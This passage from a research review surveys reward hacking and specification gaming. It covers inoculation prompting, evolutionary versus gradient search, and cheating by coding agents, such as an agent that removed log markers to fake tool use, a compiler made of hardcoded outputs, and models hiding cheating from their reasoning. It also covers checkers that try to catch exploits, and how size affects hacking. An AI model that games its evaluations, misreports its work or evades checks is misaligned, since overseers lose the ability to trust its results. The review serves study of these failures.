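The researchers reduced the spread by changing the instructions the model received during training, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. When the instructions allowed cheating, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less misconduct elsewhere. Strictly prohibiting cheating increased misconduct. Anthropic's explanation is that permission stops the model from associating cheating with wrongdoing. Rewarding a model for cheating against instructions may strengthen a general willingness to do what it should not, and this is less likely when the cheating is permitted.

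Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both effects with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a program could pass only by exploiting them. They then tested the model for misconduct in simulated situations, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those that learned to cheat under a permissive prompt ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to.

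This comparison is some of the best evidence that a score doesn't determine a policy's aims. Both groups trained on the same problems with the same reward, and both learned to exploit the tests. But their training instructions differed, and they behaved very differently afterwards.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the permissive attitude before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had neither the documents nor a permissive prompt. Its misalignment scores in individual runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The model's stated view of cheating therefore poorly predicted how training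 on cheating would affect it.

The benefit of inoculation prompting varies across studies. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in a separate 2026 replication, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the method only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The same paper reports that Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

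The method may work partly by limiting when a behaviour appears. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which studied supervised training on examples, suggests that a model may learn to show an unwanted trait only when a particular cue is present. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a clear case in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time during training when the prompt included an added instruction, but almost never did so when the researchers removed the instruction. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on the prompt and that the models have not deeply internalised it.

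Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Misbehaviour was less common, but still occurred, when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. These experiments used supervised training, so the rates may differ under reinforcement learning.

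In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers. The resulting GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22%.

A trained model may therefore not have one aim that governs its behaviour everywhere. When Anthropic's researchers tried to correct their cheating model with further training on human feedback, it then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks, so a test that used only conversation would have missed the misalignment.

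## Do evolutionary search and gradient learning exploit a score differently?

In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours, while enemies give chase. In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter included it in *Back to Basics*, a study of a simple evolution strategy on Atari games, with the game's points as the fitness. One of the evolved networks stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The jump cost a life, but the points for destroying the enemy earned a new one, so the network did the same thing over and over. Another network finished the first level and then hopped about in an apparently random way, which triggered a bug. The game never moved on to the second level, the cubes blinked, and the score climbed towards a million. (The same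 network triggered the bug in only a minority of its test games.)

The study compared evolution strategies with each other, so it doesn't show whether a gradient learner would have found the same bug. A fair comparison needs to give both methods the same flawed score, the same starting policy and a similar amount of search, and few later experiments come close to that.

### Evolution strategies on language models

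Qiu and colleagues, who perturb all of a language model's parameters at once, made two comparisons with reinforcement learning. The first measured ability on the Countdown task, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The reward depends only on the outcome. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, solved 10% of the problems before training and 60.5% after training with evolution strategies. The best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5% using GRPO, the group-based policy-gradient method from *DeepSeekMath*.

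The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, solved almost no problems before training. It solved 14.4% after training with evolution strategies and 0.5% after GRPO. This is probably because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all fail, whereas evolution strategies test perturbed copies of the model, which may solve problems that the original never solves.

Countdown's checker is hard to game, so these figures aren't direct evidence about exploits. They are still relevant because a method that barely raises a score has little chance to exploit it, and evolution strategies raised the score a lot in these runs.

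The second comparison used a deliberately incomplete reward. The reward was higher the closer the length of Qwen-2.5-7B's answer came to that of the shortest correct answer, and it did not depend on whether the answer was right. With little or no KL penalty, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. The model trained with evolution strategies never produced nonsense, even without a KL penalty, although its mean rewards at two settings (0.89 and 0.92) were slightly higher than GRPO's without a penalty (0.87).

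### Is a distribution harder to hack?

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the average score of a distribution of parameter settings, while reinforcement learning optimises a single setting. An isolated exploit seldom has other high-scoring settings around it, so it adds little to that average.

Suppose honest answers score 1 and an exploit scores 10, but only 1% of the perturbed copies around the current model use the exploit. The copies then average 1.09. An evolution strategy would get a higher average by moving to a region where every copy answers honestly and scores 1.2.

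However, a policy gradient also maximises an average, taken over the responses that the model might give. If 1% of those responses use the exploit, that average is 1.09 too. Reinforcement learning can then make the exploiting response more and more likely, until the model gives it every time and the average is 10. But an evolution strategy with a fixed cloud width can reach 10 only if it finds a region of parameters where nearly every copy uses the exploit.

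The explanation therefore works for fragile exploits, which a small change in the parameters destroys. But a tendency to give very short answers, or to leave out the hard part of a task, could survive small changes as well as a real skill does. The Q\*bert networks also came from an evolution strategy, and at least the first exploit was sturdy enough to repeat throughout a game.

Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation, which may fit the conciseness result better. Reinforcement learning samples every token at random, so a long response has many chances to include an odd token that happens to raise the score. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being a nonsense symbol that did this, about 10% of 100-token responses would contain one. In their evolution strategy, each perturbed copy always picks its most likely token, so exploits don't arise from random sampling of tokens. If this explanation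 is right, the two methods differ in how they find exploits, and the difference would shrink for an exploit the model already used often.

The experiment is too narrow to distinguish between these explanations. It used one model, one reward and one visible kind of hack, with four runs at each setting. If evolution strategies hacked this reward in a quarter of runs, there would still be a 10% chance of seeing no hacks in eight runs.

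### Forgetting and drift

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown:

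| Model and study | GRPO, best accuracy | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies did about equally well in both studies, but GRPO did far better in the second. The large advantage Qiu and colleagues found for evolution strategies may therefore be due in good part to how they ran reinforcement learning, even though they searched for good settings for each model.

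To see how training affected an ability outside the task, Abdi and colleagues also tested the Countdown-trained Qwen model on HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions about how a situation continues. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far from the original model as GRPO had. Evolution strategies changed most of them, whereas GRPO left around 95% almost untouched.

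The update rule explains why the changes are so widespread. The random perturbations, weighted by normalised scores, don't cancel exactly, even for a parameter that has no effect on the score. With $N$ copies and step size $\alpha$, they typically change such a parameter by $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ per iteration. Qiu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $N = 30$ in one of their conciseness runs, which gives a change of about 0.00009, roughly 90 times the cutoff below which Abdi and colleagues counted a parameter as unchanged. After 500 iterations, the parameter would typically be about 0.002 from its starting value.

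Forgetting earns no reward, so it isn't specification gaming. It still widens the specification gap if the designer wanted the model to keep its other abilities, and the training score doesn't show it. Qiu and colleagues took a low KL divergence as a sign that the model had kept its earlier behaviour, but they measured the divergence on prompts from the conciseness task. A model can stay close to the original on those prompts and still get worse at something else.

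Abdi and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking, so their results don't contradict the absence of nonsense answers. But the results do weaken the case that evolution strategies are the gentler method overall.

### A contest over loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, gave several search methods the same number of attempts at exploiting a set of rules. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated regulations. They built 32 of these from real regulations by removing the amendments that had closed loopholes. A language model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model turned the plan into actions, simulated the consequences and scored them.

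The researchers planted loopholes in the other 40 regulations, half of which had realistic settings and half of which were rewritten versions set in invented worlds. Liu and colleagues measured each method's recall, the share of known amendments that at least one of its strategies would have made necessary.

| Method | Real | Realistic, planted | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
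| Evolutionary prompt search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Best-of-*n* | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |

On the real regulations, 91% of reinforcement learning's strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for evolutionary search. This lead came late, since recall was 44% for reinforcement learning and 43% for evolutionary search when counting only the first strategy each method found. Evolutionary search also produced strategies that a judging model rated as more severe but much less feasible, often because they relied on made-up institutional details.

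The planted loopholes tell a different story. Reinforcement learning only tied with evolutionary search in the realistic settings and was well behind both it and best-of-*n* in the invented worlds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to there being little left to find once a search has hit the planted loophole. Even so, a claim that reinforcement learning is generally better at finding loopholes doesn't fit these columns. (Models trained on the real regulations did at least 15 points better on the planted ones than models trained on those directly, at the best checkpoint.)

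The comparison in SocioHack also doesn't quite test Qiu and colleagues' explanation, because reinforcement learning changed the model's parameters, while the evolutionary method left them alone and used a language model to combine and alter pieces of text. Equal numbers of attempts also don't mean equal computation, since only reinforcement learning used computation for training. Training the same model by both methods on Beigi and colleagues' programming tasks would give a better comparison, because those tasks have known loopholes and complete hidden tests.

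### Why the patches didn't settle it

When a strategy in SocioHack succeeded, a language model wrote a rule against it. Liu and colleagues added the rule to the regulation, and any later plan that broke it earned nothing. They extended training from 10 iterations to 100 in five environments. In most of these, the best scores came early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing until the end.

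Their explanation is that many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. In the environment based on airline tickets, a ticket from A to C with a change at B sometimes costs less than a ticket from A to B, so a traveller who wants to reach B can buy the longer ticket and skip the last flight. One real amendment sends checked bags to the ticket's final destination. This stops only travellers who check a bag, and in the plan that reinforcement learning produced, travellers bring carry-on luggage. Travellers still have a reason to look for other ways to skip the flight as long as the longer ticket is cheaper.

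A patch is also a written rule, with its own gap between wording and purpose. In the environments based on drug patents and credit cards, later strategies kept the same exploit but adapted it to the wording of the patches. Many scored lower than the early ones, so the patches had some effect. But after a patch for the last exploit, the policy can still search for strategies that satisfy the new wording, and the original reward still reinforces those that defeat the rule's purpose.

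Making the score's penalties up to 20 times larger didn't solve this. It delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed recall.

### Mutations written by a language model

GenProg, like other older evolutionary programs, changed code blindly, so it could delete its answer files only by accident. In newer systems, a language model writes the mutations. The model reads a description of the problem, the current program and often its past scores, and then proposes an edit. Evaluation and selection work as before.

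This changes where exploits come from. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code, including test code and tricks for getting past it, so programs that interfere with their own measurement don't have to arise by chance.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but one user reported that it "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Python finds a list's length by calling a method defined in the list's class, so the program could give the evaluator a false length without changing the evaluator's code. Another mathematician found that searches that appeared successful often turned out to be cheating.

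Two systems from 2025 had similar problems. Sakana AI reported very large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved code for graphics processors. After outside users questioned the results, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang and colleagues evolved coding agents that rewrote their own code. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run. The researchers tried scoring agents on avoiding such false claims, using markers in the logs to show when an agent had really used a tool, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

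### How one exploit takes over

A single exploit can matter a great deal in a population because its descendants inherit it. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 has an exploit that gives it $r$ times the fitness of the rest. Under *proportional selection*, each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. If $x_t$ is the exploit's expected share after $t$ generations and offspring are exact copies, then

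$$x_{t+1} = \frac{r\,x_t}{1+(r-1)\,x_t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = r^{\,t}\,\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}$$

The odds multiply by $r$ in every generation. If they start at 1 to 99 and $r = 2$, the exploit's share of the population is 7.5% after three generations, about 56% after seven (odds of 128 to 99), and 91% after ten. With $r = 5$, the share passes half after three generations.

This calculation leaves out chance. In a population of 100, a lone candidate with twice the usual fitness has about a 14% chance of leaving no offspring in the first generation, and about a 20% chance that its line dies out before it becomes common. Such losses offer little protection against exploits if the mutation operator keeps producing new ones.

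Mutation can also break an exploit. If a rare exploit would otherwise grow by a factor of $r$ per generation, but each copy loses it with probability $m$, it grows by a factor of $r(1-m)$ instead. With $r = 2$, the exploit would not spread if blind mutations broke it more than half the time. A language model used to mutate programs is more likely than blind mutation to keep the parts that seem to earn a high score, and it may improve them.

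Evolution strategies spread exploits differently because they keep one central model and discard its perturbed copies after each update. If one of 30 copies finds an exploit and the other 29 all get the same score, the exploiting copy gets a normalised score of $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4. With the conciseness settings above and a perturbation size of 0.001, the centre then moves about 9% of the way towards that copy, however large the exploit's raw score. The next 30 copies may or may not find the exploit again, whereas a population of programs would already contain several working copies of it.

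In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) came across such an exploit by running more searches than usual. The task was to schedule database transactions so that they finish quickly. The evaluator checked that the schedule listed no transaction twice but not that it listed them all. One method's best program scheduled only 1 of the 100 transactions in each test workload and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Only 2 of that method's 40 searches found programs of this kind, so a researcher who ran one search would probably have missed the exploit.

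In a companion paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the exploit spread. In the worst search, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

The exploit also distorted a comparison between methods. Before the audit, the evolutionary method appeared to do about five times as well as independent sampling, where the model writes each program from scratch. Once both methods had to place every transaction, the advantage was 2%. The original gap suggests that none of the 8,000 independent samples scored as highly as the exploit, which the evolutionary method found with the same number of proposals. This may be because a program can approach the exploit in stages, dropping some transactions first and more later.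 A program from another evolutionary method dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload. This is only one exploit on one task, but building on earlier candidates probably helped the search game its score.

### Restricting what the search can edit

One safeguard is to let the model change only a marked part of the program. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used program evolution on ten problems in computer systems research. They found that hacks were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could make only limited edits.

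In a task called Prism, the program had to place language models on processors without exceeding the processors' memory. When it rewrote the whole program, the search deleted the variable that held the memory limit. This caused an error, but the new program caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud providers, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chose the route. A full rewrite let it leave out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

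Limited edits would have protected the memory limit by preventing the search from changing it. They are less useful when the function that the search is allowed to edit can itself return a fraudulent answer. A scheduler can return one transaction, or a program can return a list with a false length, without changing any other code. Limited edits also make it harder to find a solution with a different structure. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing any code that the search doesn't need to change, then starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

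### Looking for loopholes before the run

AlphaEvolve's developers added a critique agent, which reads the problem statement, starting program and evaluation function and looks for ways to cheat. Its instructions list patterns the team had seen before. Users can also run a quick local test. Both checks take little time and computation compared with a search, which may run for days and call a language model thousands of times.

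Bäuerle and colleagues describe the critique agent as a valuable safety net that caught common hacks. Their evidence is interviews and usage records, without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how many hacks the agent prevented. Hacks were still common once searches began, which isn't surprising, because the agent works from a list of old exploits and the search can find new ones. The mathematicians usually responded by doing a short exploratory run, watching what went wrong, repairing the score and starting again.

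### Keeping suspect programs out of the parent pool

A third safeguard works during the search. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a system called Vesper in which a second agent reads each program after it is scored. If the agent judges that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent.

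The takeover calculation shows how good such a checker has to be. If it catches a fraction $c$ of the copies of an exploit, a rare exploit grows by a factor of $r(1-c)$ per generation and dies out if

$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

A checker can therefore stop an exploit with twice the usual fitness by catching just over half of its copies. If the exploit has five times the usual fitness, the checker has to catch more than 80%. This assumes that the checker has an independent chance of catching each copy. If it always misses a particular exploit, that exploit spreads as though there were no checker. Selection then favours the exploits that the checker misses, as it favoured the organisms that halted during Ofria's test.

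Ishibashi and colleagues tried Vesper on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex writing the programs, the checker flagged 8% of candidates in one configuration and 17% in another. With the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, it flagged none. These figures are averages over two runs on one task, and no one independently counted the hacks the checker missed or the legitimate programs it rejected.

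When Ishibashi and colleagues turned the checker off for the stronger model, the highest score in the system's records exceeded 10 billion. No real packing can score above 2.88, because the circles' total area can't be more than 1. A simple upper limit therefore easily catches the crudest exploits. They discarded scores above 3 before comparing results, though a false score of 2.7 would have passed this filter.

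Their figures don't support their conclusion that the checker improved the stronger model's results. In one configuration, the best valid score was 2.636 with or without the checker, and in the other it was 2.631 with it and 2.636 without. The smaller model, which produced no detected hacks, did slightly worse with the checker, which used up part of the fixed token budget. Even without the checker, then, exploits didn't stop the search from finding good valid programs. Vesper kept five partly separate populations and drew 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring candidates, which may have preserved lineages without exploits.

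A checker can still be worth using if it saves the researcher from reporting a false result, but reading or rerunning a program isn't always enough. Oved and colleagues found a Cloudcast program that supplied its own network data, which the simulator then used to calculate the cost. Each rerun gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the original network exposed it. The transaction exploit would have been much easier to catch, since the system only had to count the transactions each candidate scheduled.

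## Does the gap grow as systems become larger?

In the circle-packing experiment, the checker flagged only programs written by the stronger of the two coding models. This fits a common expectation that larger systems find more ways to game a score. But a comparison of two models can't establish a trend, and "larger" can refer to several changes that may not all have the same effect.

### What "larger" can mean

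When the corridor robot earned a point for each visit to cell 2 and a large reward for reaching the goal, pacing before finishing raised the score only for a policy that could count its steps. A policy with more parameters may be able to count. More training gives the search longer to find that behaviour in a network that could already represent it. Finer actions and better sensing also add options. For example, a robot that can observe the time remaining can pace until it has just enough time to reach the goal. A longer task has more places where the score and the intention can differ. A group of agents makes more attempts than one agent, and its members may share what they find.

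Extra parameters have one guaranteed effect. If the larger set of policies contains every policy in the smaller set, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{large}}} J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{small}}} J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$$

so the best available proxy return can't fall. Nothing similar holds for the true return of the policy that achieves it, which may be higher or lower than before. (Training may also fail to find that policy.) The direction therefore has to come from experiments, and there are three main hypotheses:

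- The gap widens, because larger systems can find and carry out exploits that are beyond smaller ones.
- The gap narrows, because larger systems are better at the intended task and so have less need of exploits.
- The gap depends mainly on the training and the evaluator, and size by itself says little.

### Larger policies in simulated traffic

The classic evidence that the gap widens comes from Pan and colleagues, who in 2022 trained policies of different sizes on their nine faulty proxies. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In five cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it dropped abruptly at a particular size.

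The clearest case is the car that raises the average speed by stopping instead of merging. Only larger networks learned to do this. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second, and a car that merges slows everyone, itself included, to 28. Merging gives an average speed of 28, while stopping gives 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. With only 10 cars already driving, stopping would give an average of 27.3, and merging would be better. The exploit therefore works only when there are enough other cars to outweigh the stationary one.

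Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of the policy's information, each in one simulation. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. They had found no drop from larger networks with this kind of fault, so more parameters and more training can have different effects on similar proxies. In the traffic simulation, controlling the car's acceleration in finer steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly constant. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

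Two of the five drops depend on the choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward also included a political penalty for restricting people before the danger was visible. In the blood-glucose simulation, larger networks reduced patients' risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Some designers would prefer the larger network's policy in both cases.

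Size also helped in one case. Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks generally steered better, survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.)

These were small networks trained from scratch in simulators, and the researchers chose the faults in the proxy rewards. The experiments show that increasing a network's size can by itself make a tolerable proxy harmful, and that good results from a small policy don't guarantee good results from a larger one trained with the same reward.

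### Can a designer see the shift coming?

An abrupt drop is hard to predict from a trend. A designer who had tested only the networks that merged would have had no evidence that the next size up would stop. Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of their cases, including cases where hacking occurred, so a positive correlation does not rule out hacking.

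They therefore asked whether a program could detect a bad policy without seeing its true reward. The detector gets a *trusted policy*, usually a small or medium-sized network that people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities the two policies give each action. It then averages these differences over the whole run or takes their range, and marks the policy as suspect if the result is large.

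Pan and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspect than a randomly chosen acceptable one, a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

| Task and fault | Average difference (Jensen-Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
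| Merging, speed in place of commuting time | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The names in brackets refer to two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions. The averaging detector did best on three tasks and was close to guessing on the other two, including the one where the car does not merge. A designer would have to know the kind of failure in advance to pick the right detector. The test sets were small, with 10 to 23 policies each, and left out any policy that was hard to label.

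Another difficulty is that the method measures difference from a trusted policy, and a larger network may differ because it has found a better way to do the task. The more capable the network is relative to a small trusted policy, the less the comparison helps to identify which differences are harmful.

### A reversal at 70 billion parameters

A more recent result about a remedy also seems to support the view that the gap widens. *Consistency training* fine-tunes a language model, often on its own answers, so that its answers agree across different samples or phrasings of a question. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained models to misbehave in a controlled way. For reward hacking, the training examples showed low-stakes exploits such as writing the test answers into a program or choosing the most lenient grader. They then applied consistency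 training and measured whether the misbehaviour became more or less common.

In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, methods that train on the model's own answers reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, they reduced it in none of ten runs, and the rate of reward hacking rose by 23 percentage points on average. The contrast holds within one model family, since the rate fell by about 15 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter versions of the same two Llama models.

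Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out exploits more coherently. If so, a larger model's answers would consistently be exploits, and training the answers to agree with each other would reinforce them. Smaller models' exploits may be erratic, so the same training would tend to remove them.

But the training also differed between sizes. The 70-billion-parameter models went through their training data 20 times, at half the learning rate, while the smaller models went through the reward-hacking data three times. The ten large runs also came from five methods applied once each to two closely related models. Africa and Mani call the result exploratory.

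Another of their experiments suggests that the source of the answers matters. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers half of which came from a 70-billion-parameter model, reward hacking fell by only 2.4 points, compared with 24.9 when none came from the larger model. The larger model's answers may therefore weaken the remedy regardless of the size of the model trained on them.

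Other kinds of misbehaviour didn't follow the same pattern. Consistency training reduced *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad advice leads to broader misconduct, in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters, compared with 61% of runs at the smaller sizes. Even if size caused the reversal for reward hacking, consistency training doesn't generally work less well in larger models.

### Stronger models and longer programs

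Some of the best evidence that the gap narrows comes from programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked its features one at a time. A second set, hidden from the agents, checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests separately covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query.

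The specification already required these combinations, so a sound program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the fraction of tests passed. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a general knowledge test, did better on the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller. None of the gaps reached zero.

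Deliberate exploits were rare and didn't cause most of the gap. In the most common failure, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This is a specification gap in the sense used here, because the score overstated how well the program did the intended job. But a weaker model may produce such a program because it can't design a better one. The smaller gaps of stronger models are therefore evidence of greater competence, but weaker evidence of what those models would do with an exploit they recognised.

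One strong agent, OpenAI's Codex, did find such an exploit. Asked to write a C compiler, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program and printed the stored output. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

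The gap grew with the size of the task, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the length of a reference solution. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation. A plausible reason for the trend is that the number of possible combinations of features grows much faster than the number of features, while the visible tests cover only the individual features.

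The effects of model strength and task length can offset each other. If the slope holds, a task three times as long adds about 13 points to the 90th percentile (27 × log₁₀ 3). A team that adopts a stronger model and gives it longer tasks could see its worst gaps grow, even if the new model would have smaller gaps on the old tasks.

More searching didn't reliably narrow the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew as the agents continued. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database but raised it by 25 points for the C compiler.

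The comparison between models doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the models came from different developers, were trained differently, and in some cases ran inside different agent software. Claude Code, which used the strong model Opus 4.6, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

### One model family at four sizes

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of size. They trained four Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received a picture and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones.

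They compared several rewards. The simplest scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions. A better reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer. Another added points for mentioning things in the picture, again by matching keywords. A much larger model from the same family then judged which responses were reward hacking. On clear-cut questions, the rates were:

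| Parameters | Form only | Form and answer | Form, answer and picture keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

In the table, hacking fell with model size under every reward, which is evidence that the gap narrows as systems grow. But hacking didn't disappear, and under the simplest reward almost all of the fall came before models reached 8 billion parameters. The evaluator also had a strong effect. Checking the answer reduced hacking at every size, but adding the picture keywords increased it again, because a model could mention objects without using them in its answer.

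The results are less encouraging when the judge compares each response with one from the same model before reinforcement learning. Under the simplest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model gave a worse response in 54.9% of cases, although only 18.3% of its responses counted as hacking. With the answer check, the share of worse responses fell overall as size increased, but not steadily (40.0%, 35.3%, 41.7% and 26.4%). Much of the damage from a poor reward can therefore go uncounted even when the hacking rate falls.

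The effect of model size also depended on the training method. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away a point for anything else. They compared GRPO with two related methods, RLOO and DAPO, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. As the models grew, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO.

These results cover one family of models and mainly one kind of task, and the judge may miss some of the same things these models miss. Still, they support the second and third hypotheses together. Larger models hacked less in most of the comparisons, and how much less depended on the reward and training method.

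### Cheating rates and their denominators

Tests of the most advanced models are more current, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of size. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has begun to check for cheating in its tests of models' cybersecurity abilities. In these tests, a model must find hidden strings in a simulated computer system by an intended route. AISI defines cheating as taking an action outside the task or against its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026).

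All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that Britain's AISI tested in cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives the rate as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI also found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

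Five models from two developers can't show how cheating depends on size, because the models differ in training as well as ability. The difference between the two rates is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. With 100 runs per model, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance, while with 1,000 it would be convincing.

Charting such rates alongside those from other studies could show a misleading trend if the studies used different methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety but declined to calculate any combined effect, because the studies used different tasks, judges and numbers of attempts. It avoided comparing figures across papers when a difference in method changed the quantity being estimated.

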